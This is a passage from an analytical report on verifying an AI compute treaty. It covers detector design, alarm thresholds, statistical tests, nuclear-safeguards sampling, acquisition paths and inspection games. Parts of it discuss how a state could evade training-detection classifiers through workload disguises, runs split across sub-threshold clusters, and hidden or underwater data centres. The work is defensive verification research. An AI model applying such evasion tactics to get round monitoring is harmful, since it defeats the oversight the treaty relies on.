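A proper test would record telemetry, supply current, building power and network traffic during the same disguised runs. A single red team would know how every detector works and the rule that combines them, and would search for the disguise that evades the combined system with the least overhead. The verifier would set the whole system's false-alarm rate beforehand. The results would include how often each detector caught runs that the others missed, which separate tests cannot measure.

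The red team would also measure the total evasion penalty, because it may not equal the sum of the separate penalties. Rahman and Tajdari say that the penalty accumulates across layers, but they did not test this. Suppose one disguise halves training throughput to fool the chip classifier, and another needs 93% more text to hide the rhythm from the power meter. If a state needs both and the slowdowns multiply, the run takes 2 × 1.93, or about 3.9 times as long. If one change to the schedule defeats both detectors, the run might take only twice as long.

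None of the studies described here ran such a test. Rahman and Tajdari recorded two channels together but attacked only the telemetry classifier. The tests of supply current, facility power and network traffic each covered one channel, and Kimpson and colleagues tried their disguises one at a time.

A small version of this test looks feasible now. Two eight-chip servers joined by a network would produce all four signals. A team could start by running the published disguises on these servers to see which ones the combined detectors miss. Reproducing the power rhythm of thousands of chips would still require a simulation or access to a large data centre.

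## Alarm thresholds when an alarm can trigger an inspection

A verifier that combines many signals still has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts. A strict threshold misses violations, while a loose one leads to inspections of sites that have done nothing wrong. Each of these inspections risks exposing an honest state's secrets and makes the next alarm easier to dismiss.

Rahman and Tajdari scored a 30-second window every 15 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. That is 5,760 windows a day per chip, so a chip that never trains anything would raise about 176 alarms daily. At a site with 10,000 such chips, about 306 would be flagged as training at any moment. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and a verifier counted all flagged time as training, the total would pass the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10²² operations in about nine hours and its ban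 threshold of 10²⁴ in about 38 days.

### The threshold and the disguise

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate, with one point for each possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight line between those corners, and a better detector's curve rises further above that line.

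The curve on which the verifier chooses a point depends on how the state disguises its training, because every disguise moves the scores of training runs closer to those of permitted work. The table gives detection rates for three kinds of training.

| False-alarm rate | Training of familiar kinds | Diluted LoRA, held out | Best white-box disguise, before hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 66% | 17% |
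| 3.06% | 98.9% | 43% | 6% |
| 1% | 97% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 8% | 0.3% |

Only the detection rates in the 3.06% row are measured. The other rows assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width. The 6% comes from an earlier version of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari did not publish that version's false-alarm rate, so the table assumes it was the same as the later version's.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces detection of familiar training by 13 percentage points, but it eliminates more than four-fifths of the detections of diluted LoRA. A verifier who looked only at familiar training would underestimate this loss, so the verifier should choose the threshold from the curve for the disguise that its red team has found hardest to detect.

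### Pooling windows

A verifier can wait for several flags close together, as Kimpson's three-of-five rule does, or count flags over a whole day. The next table compares these rules for one chip, assuming that the detection rates are shares of windows and that errors in different windows are independent. The second and third rules use every other window so that the windows don't overlap.

| Rule | Alarms per day, permitted work | Alarms per day, diluted LoRA | Alarms per day, best white-box disguise |
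|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged window | 176 | 2,454 | 346 |
| Three flags in a block of five windows | 0.16 | 209 | 1.1 |
| More than 130 flags in a day's 2,880 windows | 0.00001 | 1 | 1 |

Under the daily rule, a site with 10,000 chips would have a false alarm about every 11 days, and the verifier would still catch a disguised workload with only 6% of its windows flagged. Pooling would nearly solve the problem if the independence assumption held.

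The classifier's errors are probably not independent from one window to the next. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for windows of 15 to 120 seconds. If the errors were random noise, longer windows should have removed most of them. A majority vote over eight independent 15-second windows, each wrong 1.8% of the time, would be wrong less than once in 100,000 votes. More likely, the classifier keeps making the same mistake about the same workloads.

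Even slight clustering weakens pooling a great deal. If the errors in n windows have a correlation of ρ with each other, the windows carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, a day's 2,880 windows are worth about 97. The daily rule would then raise a false alarm on roughly one chip-day in six instead of one in 100,000. In the extreme case, a 3% false-alarm rate could mean that the classifier is always wrong about 3% of permitted jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened classifier did this with Kimpson's prompt reading, all of which it labelled as training. Watching such a job for longer only makes the verifier more confident in the wrong answer. Longer observation doesn't expose a disguise that the classifier misses consistently either.

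Pooling across chips has a similar limit, because the classifier tends to make the same errors on chips running the same job. Ten thousand chips running five jobs may give the verifier little more than five independent observations. Averaging over a whole site can also hide a small violation. If a state ran diluted LoRA on 100 chips out of 10,000, the share of flagged windows at the site would rise from 3.06% to 3.46%, and an ordinary change in the permitted work could move it by more than that. Pooling over groups of chips that exchange a lot of data makes more sense, since a large training run has to use such a group.

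### Tests that stop when the evidence is strong enough

The verifier doesn't need to count flags for a full day if the first ten minutes are already convincing. It can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s for inspecting munitions and which ends as soon as the data are sufficient. The verifier first chooses two rates, p₀ for how often permitted work is flagged and p₁ for how often the disguised work it wants to catch is flagged. It then keeps a running score for each chip, adding ln(p₁/p₀) for a flagged window and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative, for an unflagged one. It raises an alarm if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the chip if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α and β are the chances of a false alarm and a miss that the verifier will tolerate.

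For diluted LoRA, with p₀ at 3.06% and p₁ at 42.6%, each flagged window adds 2.63 to the running score and each unflagged window subtracts 0.52. If the verifier tolerates one false alarm in a million tests and a 1% chance of a miss, the test raises an alarm at 13.8 and clears the workload at −4.6. It would catch diluted LoRA after 17 windows on average, or about eight and a half minutes, and clear permitted work after about five and a half minutes. For the disguise flagged 6% of the time, a test designed with that rate as p₁ would need about 1,200 windows, or ten hours.

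But the verifier has to choose a test designed for the right disguise. In the test built for diluted LoRA, the score drifts downwards for any workload flagged in fewer than about 17% of its windows, so the test would clear the disguise that is flagged in only 6%. A verifier who doesn't know which disguise to expect can run several tests at once, but must then split the tolerated false alarms among them.

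False alarms also accumulate over repeated tests. A chip cleared every five and a half minutes goes through about 270 tests a day. At a site with 10,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of one in a million tests would still produce two or three false alarms a day. This calculation again assumes that windows are independent. An honest job that the classifier flagged 29% of the time, as Kimpson's signature check did with text generation on new days, would push the score up and set off an alarm.

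### The base-rate problem

Even a good test raises mostly false alarms if violations are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it instead raised a false alarm on one event in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because false alarms come from innocent events, which vastly outnumber intrusions.

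Suppose a treaty verifier scores each data centre once a month, and one facility-month in 1,000 involves cheating. If the system catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest facility-months, the share of alarms that are real is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

In 1,000 facility-months, the verifier would expect ten false alarms and about one real one. Increasing the detection rate to 100% would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

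An 8% chance of a violation can still justify an inspection. If an inspection reliably settles the matter, it is worth making whenever missing a violation would be at least 11 times as bad as an unnecessary inspection. Many governments would accept that ratio for a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe. It is harder to keep the alarm credible when 11 of every 12 inspections find nothing. Axelsson cites studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggest that most lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

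The figure of one in 1,000 is also a guess. Nobody knows how often states would cheat on an AI treaty, and the rate would depend partly on how likely they thought they were to be caught. If a verifier had already used intelligence reports to put the chance of cheating at a particular site at one in 20, the same alarm would raise it to 83%. A verifier should therefore use a classifier alarm to raise its existing estimate of the chance of cheating, rather than treat the alarm as proof.

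A treaty might also base the threshold on the number of inspections its parties will accept. Wasil and colleagues note that New START, the American-Russian nuclear arms treaty, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. If an AI treaty allowed the same number and covered 200 data centres, the monthly false-alarm rate per data centre could be at most 0.75%, even if there were no violations to investigate.

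### How treaties handle suspicion

Chemical weapons inspectors have the strongest formal right to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

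As of 2025, no state had used its right to request a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, published the update. Members had not requested the related investigation of alleged use either, although OPCW inspectors went to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere on missions arranged case by case. OPCW staff may not initiate an investigation themselves, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

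States have used the milder steps. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally asked Russia for clarification through the Council, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, within the ten days the convention allows, and France wrote to the Council again in May.

The reluctance to go further is probably political. A challenge inspection is a public accusation, and if the team finds nothing, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and should help pay for the visit. An accuser who relied on a classifier would expect to be wrong 11 times out of 12.

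Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve an inspection, so 22 members can prevent one by withholding their votes. No such vote has taken place, because the treaty has not entered into force. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead if as few as 11 members decline to block it. For a classifier with many false alarms, requiring a vote to approve inspections would screen out weak cases, but it would also let a powerful state's allies protect it from inspection.

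The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, can request a special inspection when a state's information and explanations are inadequate. In February 1993, after its analysis of plutonium samples contradicted what North Korea had declared, it asked to inspect two sites there that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency never inspected the sites, but the refusal led its board to report North Korea to the UN Security Council. A right to inspect can therefore be useful even when a state refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has something to hide, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation.

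### A graduated response

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for companies. Acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes specifying how long to wait before responding. A treaty verifier can learn more during the wait by collecting further evidence in steps, each more intrusive than the last.

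The verifier would first ask what was running on the flagged chips and require the operator to preserve its records. It could then request data, such as raw recordings, network traffic and the chips' activity logs. In a code review, inspectors would read the program and run it to see whether it reproduces the suspicious signal. During a visit, they would check the chips' identifiers against the declared inventory, look for tampering and interview staff.

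Suppose a data request and a code review each clear 90% of false alarms but wrongly clear 10% of real violations. The table covers 100,000 facility-months, with the same rates as before.

| Stage | Violations remaining | Honest cases remaining | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After an alarm | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| After the data request | 81 | 100 | 45% |
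| After the code review | 73 | 10 | 88% |

The verifier would make 83 visits instead of 1,089, and nearly nine in ten would find a violation, but it would miss 17 violations that had set off an alarm. It could miss more, because a state that had prepared a disguise would also prepare logs and code to match it. The verifier could limit these misses by visiting a few randomly chosen sites that had passed the earlier steps.

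The early steps can have a loose threshold because they take little effort and are private, while a visit needs a strict one. The early steps also have to be quick. A run at the draft treaty's limit takes about 12 days on 1,000 chips, so a state allowed ten days to answer a query could nearly finish before the verifier asked for any data. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must wait 60 days before calling a special conference over an unresolved concern, unless the matter is urgent. An AI treaty would need deadlines of hours or days for the first two steps.

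### States that provoke false alarms

An inspected state could also set off alarms on purpose. It might run large batches of offline inference that look like training, let inspectors find nothing, and repeat this until the other parties loosened the threshold or stopped responding, at which point it could train. Axelsson cites a similar idea from 1948, that an intruder should try an alarmed building during normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms.

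The verifier can respond by counting alarms for each state as well as for each site. A state with 20 data centres should produce about 2.4 false alarms a year at a monthly rate of 1%. If it produced 12, the probability of getting that many by chance would be below one in 100,000. Because one unusual but honest job could cause all 12, the verifier should find the job rather than treat the alarms as proof of bad faith. The state would then either get the job's signature approved after a code review or stop running the job. Both options make provoking alarms less attractive to the state, which has to reveal more of its code each time.

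If there are still more alarms than inspectors can check, the verifier should choose among them at random rather than loosen the threshold. If inspectors visited ten sites out of 50 alarms, a state that hid one real violation among them would face a 20% chance of a visit to the right site. The state would also know that its own alarms had caused the ten visits.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to be charged for requesting an abusive inspection, but it has no matching charge for a state that provokes an inspection. An AI treaty could add one by billing a state for any investigation of a job that it could have declared in advance. The charge would have to be modest, or honest states with new kinds of work would pay most of it.

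## Detection goals and acquisition paths in nuclear safeguards

A verifier has to decide how large a violation it must catch, and how soon, before it can sensibly choose an alarm threshold. The IAEA has set explicit goals for both for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards. To make that promise measurable, the agency translates it into detection goals stated in kilograms, days and probabilities.

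### From a promise to a measurable goal

The basic unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one explosive device, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
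|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds such as oxide, 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| High-enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency uses them to help decide how often to check each material. An operator could take a significant quantity all at once, or remove small amounts until they add up to one. The agency's quantity goal covers all material that goes missing between two stocktakings, while its timeliness goal calls for more frequent checks to catch a sudden loss.

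When IAEA inspectors check a sample of items, they commonly aim for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the case. Because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy, the agency sets the false-alarm rate of its statistical tests in advance, generally at about 1%.

A comparable goal for an AI treaty might be at least a 90% chance of detecting any covert training run above 10²⁴ operations within ten days, with a 1% chance per year of wrongly suspecting an honest state. Most tests of workload classifiers report a detection rate per recording, and a government can't work out from that rate whether its verifier would catch a run of that size in time.

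### How many racks to inspect

To decide how many items to check, the IAEA uses the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

Here n is the number of items to inspect, N is the number of items in the group, and β is the accepted chance of missing every falsified item. D is the smallest number of items the operator would have to falsify to obtain the goal amount. To find D, the agency divides the goal amount by the average amount per item and rounds up.

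If inspectors choose n of N items at random, any one falsified item goes unchecked with probability 1 − n/N, and all D falsified items go unchecked with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. In a store of 500 cans that each hold 2 kg of plutonium, an operator would have to empty four cans to get 8 kg. For a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can, inspectors would have to check 219.

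Now suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks of chips, and a state is secretly training on 50 of them. If the verifier accepts a 10% chance of missing all 50, the formula gives

1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/50)) ≈ 45.

Inspecting about 45 racks out of 1,000 gives a 90% chance of checking at least one of 50 misused ones. The formula gives 45.007, which the IAEA's rule rounds up to 46. This slightly overestimates the number needed, since 44 racks are enough if inspectors never check the same rack twice. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact sample size is at most three items smaller than the formula's in all cases relevant to safeguards.

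Checking a misused rack helps only if the inspectors recognise the misuse. The IAEA calls the chance that they do the identification probability. Rahman and Tajdari's hardened classifier recognised held-out diluted LoRA about 43% of the time. At that rate, the verifier would need to check 45/0.43, or about 105 racks. The table shows how the sample grows when the state misuses fewer racks.

| Misused racks out of 1,000 | Sample for a 50% chance | Sample for a 90% chance | Sample for a 90% chance if inspectors recognise 43% |
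|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 46 | 105 |
| 10 | 67 | 206 | 479 |
| 1 | 500 | 900 | Impossible |

The last column assumes that the classifier's misses are independent from rack to rack. If it makes the same error on every rack running the same disguise, inspecting all 1,000 racks gives only a 43% chance of detection. Nuclear inspectors have an easier problem because the IAEA can estimate an instrument's error from past measurements and from standards of known composition, whereas a classifier's error depends on which disguise the state has chosen.

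The formula also assumes that honest items always pass. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3%, a sample of 105 racks would produce about three false alarms, along with two real alarms. Inspectors could read the code running on all five racks, which is manageable at one site but would be much harder across hundreds.

Another hidden assumption is how quickly the state completes the run. If a rack holds 72 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second, 50 racks would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 3.2 days. The state could instead use five racks for 32 days, and a single inspection would then need to cover 370 racks for a 90% chance of checking a misused one. But the verifier would also have ten times as long, and checking a new random sample of 46 racks every 3.2 days would give it the same 90% chance before the run ended. Spreading the run over more time therefore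 doesn't help the state if the verifier keeps inspecting at a steady rate.

The evasion penalty also helps the verifier. If a disguise halved training throughput, the state would need 100 racks to keep to its 3.2-day schedule, and the sample needed at 43% recognition would drop from 105 racks to 53. Differences between racks help the state instead. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines the formula's assumption that all items hold the same amount, which matters if an operator takes all the material from as few items as possible. A state would similarly train on its fastest racks, so a verifier should sample each type of chip separately.

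### Finding the routes to a weapon

Sampling covers only the places inspectors know about. To find the others, the IAEA uses acquisition path analysis, looking for every plausible way a state could obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. In one path from the glossary, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site.

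The analysts first gather what they know about the state's past, present and planned nuclear industry. They then list the technically plausible paths, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them, and assess what the state could do at each step and how long it would take. They set technical objectives for the steps that matter, such as detecting the diversion of spent fuel, and give each a performance target, such as a required probability of detection within a certain period. A verifier could also rate each path by its cost and how easily the state could conceal it.

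Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) proposed a more formal version of the analysis in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*. They model the state's options as a network, analyse the paths through it, and then weigh the state's choices against the inspectors', which is a problem in the game theory of deterrence. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe Pathfinder, an IAEA software tool that helps different teams of analysts apply the same standards. Such tools make the analysis more consistent, but estimates of how long a path would take remain uncertain and open to bias.

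Inspectors need to catch a state at only one step of an acquisition path. If they have an independent 20% chance at each of three steps, their overall chance is 49%. Dividing effort between paths is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day of inspections at declared sites has a 5% chance of exposing a violation there, and each day of searching for hidden sites has a 1% chance of finding one. A verifier who split 120 days equally would have a 95% chance of detecting cheating at declared sites but only a 45% chance of finding a hidden site, so a state would build the hidden site. With 20 days on declared sites and 100 on the search, the chance would be about 64% on either path. Improving the strongest check can therefore waste effort.

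### States that feared discrimination

Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA developed criteria that set the same checks for every facility of a given type. The agency assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else it knew about that state. States with the most facilities therefore received the most inspections. After inspectors discovered undeclared material and activities in some states, the agency began to consider each state as a whole, and in the early 2000s it started writing separate plans for individual states. It calls this approach the state-level concept.

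The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) set out the state-level concept for the agency's Board of Governors. Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, calls the response "decidedly vitriolic" and says some states used the occasion to question existing measures. Critics feared that agency staff could single out a state for political reasons and present the decision as technical analysis.

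Russia was a prominent critic. In *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, Hibbs (2012) doubted that Russia's objections would disappear by mid-2013. In October 2014 its representative, Grigory Berdennikov, was still arguing that states should have more control. In *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014), he said that the agency's governing bodies had the right to set the core parameters of safeguards, and that this mattered more once safeguards were "tailor-made for each State".

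The IAEA (2014) responded with a longer supplementary document, in which it said the concept gave the agency no new rights and imposed no new obligations on states. The agency also limits itself to six factors when it tailors safeguards, including the type of agreement a state has signed, its nuclear industry, and its cooperation with inspectors. It describes all six as objective. This seems right for the agreement and the industry, but judging a state's cooperation leaves more room for dispute. The agency kept the approach, and by the end of 2022 it had written plans for 133 states with comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

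Rival AI powers would probably object even more strongly to an inspectorate that treated them differently from each other. A treaty could set the same goal for both, such as a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁴ operations, and let the number of inspections depend on how many chips each has. The IAEA has little experience with this, because its full safeguards apply to states that agreed not to have nuclear weapons. The main parties to an AI treaty would correspond to the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which accept safeguards voluntarily, at facilities the agency selects from lists they provide.

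### Three routes to a forbidden training run

Baker and colleagues divide AI verification into goals that resemble the IAEA's. The verifier has to confirm that declared work is what the state says it is, that known data centres have no unexplained capacity, and that the state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A state could try to break a training limit by using an undeclared site, disguising training at a declared one, or splitting the run across many sites.

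To run an undeclared site, a state would need chips that nobody is tracking. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. After further tracing, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre by its cooling equipment if it draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. These limits assume that the state isn't trying to hide the site.

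Whether a small site is useful depends on the treaty's limit. The table shows how long a run would take at three limits from different proposals, if each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is close to an H100's peak speed in a common training format, so real runs would take longer.

| Training limit (operations) | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
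| 10²⁴ | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 3 years | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 317 years | 32 years | 3 years | 116 days |

If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁷ operations, a state would need about 100,000 chips to reach the limit within a few months, and would struggle to hide them. At a limit of 10²⁴, a single container of chips would be enough. A stricter limit therefore gives a state less reason to disguise training in a monitored building, because it could more easily train in a hidden one. A treaty with a strict limit would gain little from a better workload classifier unless it also kept track of the chips.

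A state could also hide a large site underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could put 100,000 H100-class chips on the seabed. Power and cooling look feasible, but maintenance would be a serious obstacle. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and technicians often fix such faults by hand. Thermal sensors would probably not detect a running site unless it was in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to notice, because few shipyards can build the hulls and only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Teague et al. rate this route as less likely than an underground site or one disguised as industry. A verifier concerned about it should watch the shipyards and cable ships rather than search the sea.

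A state that disguises training at a declared site needs no secret purchases or construction, so it could begin quickly, but it would incur the evasion penalty. The closest nuclear parallel is a uranium enrichment plant, where the same type of machine can make reactor fuel or bomb material. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, IAEA inspectors may enter the machine halls at short notice to look around, take samples and measure radiation, under rules designed to protect the plant's technical secrets. An AI treaty could allow similar short visits to the racks, with an agreed list of instruments.

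**A run split across many sites.** The draft treaty's monitoring applies to clusters with the capacity of 16 or more H100 chips. A state could stay below that threshold by splitting a run across 25 clusters of 15 chips. At the same speed as before, these would reach 10²⁴ operations in 31 days, if methods that rarely synchronise worked without loss across that many sites. A state could also use a small share of the chips at each of many declared sites. A verifier that scores each site separately would struggle to notice the run.

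Nuclear inspectors face a related trick that the IAEA calls borrowing, in which an operator moves material from one plant to another so that inspectors count it twice. The agency responds by inspecting several plants at once, or by making random visits at short notice to plants whose operators report their activities in near real time. A state can move a training job between buildings much faster than it can move uranium. Random checks of records that every site had already committed to would expose a job that had moved, but only if inspectors could recognise it at one of the sites they checked.

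### What could replace the significant quantity

The draft treaty's limit on computation, 10²⁴ operations, is the obvious candidate for the unit. That is about 280,000 chip-hours for chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The unit could depend on what the state starts with, as it does for uranium. The treaty already sets a lower limit, 10²³ operations, for further training of an existing model.

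The verifier's compute accounts would resemble the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. At a site with 10,000 chips, a forbidden run is about 0.3% of a year's capacity. To detect a gap that size 90% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier would need accounts with a standard error below 0.1%. Nuclear plants that process large amounts of material have the same problem, and the IAEA warns that an operator could hide a diversion within the measurement error. The IAEA supplements its accounts with cameras and seals, and a data centre would need similar checks.

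The comparison is weaker once the run is finished. A significant quantity of plutonium makes roughly one bomb, and inspectors who find it in time can put it back under safeguards. A state can easily copy a finished model and run it wherever it has chips. It could also steal a model, which would leave inspectors no training to detect. Detection after the run ends is therefore much less useful, so the verifier has to detect the run before it ends, and the state can shorten the run by using more chips. The IAEA assumes that a state has prepared everything else before it diverts material. A cautious AI verifier would likewise assume that the state has already trained a model to just under the limit and needs only to finish it.

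A limit on computation would also have to fall over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now, but better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Suppose that amount halved every year and the treaty lowered its limit to match. In the example of 1,000 racks, a state on the same schedule would need 25 racks after one year and two after five. The sample needed for a 90% chance of checking at least one of them would rise from 46 racks to 88, and then to 684. Hidden sites would become more useful too. After five years, the container of 100 chips that needed 116 days to reach the original limit would reach the new one in less than four days.

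## Deterrence when detection is imperfect

Even a 90% chance of detection, the highest of the IAEA's usual goals, leaves a state a one in ten chance of cheating undetected. A treaty can still work if the state expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Game theorists began to study such decisions seriously in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on verification. Their models are called inspection games.

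### The deterrence condition

The simplest version appears in Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*. A state that complies scores 0. A state that cheats gains d if the verifier misses it and loses b if the verifier catches it. If the verifier catches cheating with probability P, the state's expected payoff from cheating is (1 − P)d − Pb. This is negative, so the state does better to comply, when

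P > d / (d + b).

If a state would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose if caught, a detection probability above 50% deters it. If it would gain nine times as much, the probability has to exceed 90%. The required probability depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. The IAEA's detection goals of 20%, 50% and 90% would therefore deter states whose gain is less than 0.25, 1 and 9 times their loss, respectively.

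A state that disguises its workload can be deterred with a lower probability of detection, P, because it bears the cost of the disguise, c, whether or not the disguise works. The condition for deterrence becomes P > (d − c) / (d + b).

| Gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed | If the disguise costs a fifth of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the loss if caught | 50% | 40% |
| 9 times the loss | 90% | 72% |
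| 99 times the loss | 99% | 79% |

The cost in money may be far less than a fifth of the gain. A run at the draft treaty's limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or $560,000 at an assumed $2 each. A disguise that tripled the computing would add about $1.1 million, a negligible sum for a government. Even at 10²⁷ operations, it would add only about $1.1 billion. The evasion penalty therefore deters mainly through delay. A model that arrives months late may be worth less to the state, which lowers d, and the verifier has longer to find the run, which raises P.

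### When the state can count inspections

Suppose a verifier can make one inspection in two months. If it always inspects in the first month, the state cheats in the second. In the RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) worked out how best to spread a fixed number of inspections over a fixed length of time. In the game, which von Stengel (2014) describes in *Recursive Inspection Games*, the state sees each inspection and can cheat once, and the verifier catches it only by inspecting in the period when it cheats.

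Let d and b both equal 1, and let the verifier inspect in the first month with probability q. If the state cheats in the first month, its expected payoff is (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. If it waits, the verifier uses up its inspection with probability q, and the state can then cheat safely and gain 1. Otherwise the inspection comes in the second month, so the state complies and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth q. The verifier does best when both plans are worth the same to the state, at q = 1/3. The state's expected payoff is then 1/3, compared with 1 under a predictable schedule.

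The verifier holds back its inspection two times out of three because the state can cheat freely once the inspection is over. More inspections help, but the problem remains unless there is one for every period. Under von Stengel's general formula, with d and b still equal to 1, the state's expected payoff is 0.55 with three inspections in 12 months and 0.18 with six.

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that the verifier does better if it publicly commits to a strategy, announcing the probabilities but keeping the dates secret. Suppose the verifier considers a violation it catches half as bad as one it misses. Without an announcement, the state in the two-month game cheats in the first month with probability 2/3, and at some point with probability 7/9. If the verifier commits to inspecting in the first month slightly more than a third of the time, the state does better to wait.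 It then cheats only if the inspection takes place in the first month, which happens about a third of the time.

The commitment has to bind the verifier. If the verifier expects the state to comply in the first month, it will want to save its inspection for the second, and a state that foresees this will cheat in the first. A random draw that the verifier can't override would prevent this.

Under a fixed quota of visits, like New START's 18 a year, the state can still cheat once it has seen the last inspection. One remedy is to toss a coin each month to decide whether to inspect. This still averages one inspection in two months, but the state never knows that it is safe, and its expected payoff from cheating falls to zero. A single inspection in a randomly chosen month works just as well if the state can't tell whether it has happened. A verifier can easily hide an inspection if it scores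 recordings on its own machines, but not if it has to send inspectors to the site.

### False alarms in the game

If an honest state loses f from each false alarm, and a false alarm occurs with probability α, its expected loss from complying is αf. The state then complies only if P exceeds (d + αf) / (d + b), so false alarms raise this threshold slightly.

False alarms also weaken the verifier's motive to check. When the state complies, every alarm is false, so a verifier that dislikes false alarms would rather turn the detector off. A state that expects this will cheat. Avenhaus shows that if the verifier can choose freely whether to check, the state cheats some of the time in equilibrium. In his solution, which resembles Maschler's, the verifier commits to always checking and announces a false-alarm rate just high enough that the chance of detection deters cheating, and the state complies.

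Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, describe this kind of commitment as a natural fit for inspection problems in general. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, apply it to inspections over time with false alarms and find that, under reasonable assumptions, the state complies.

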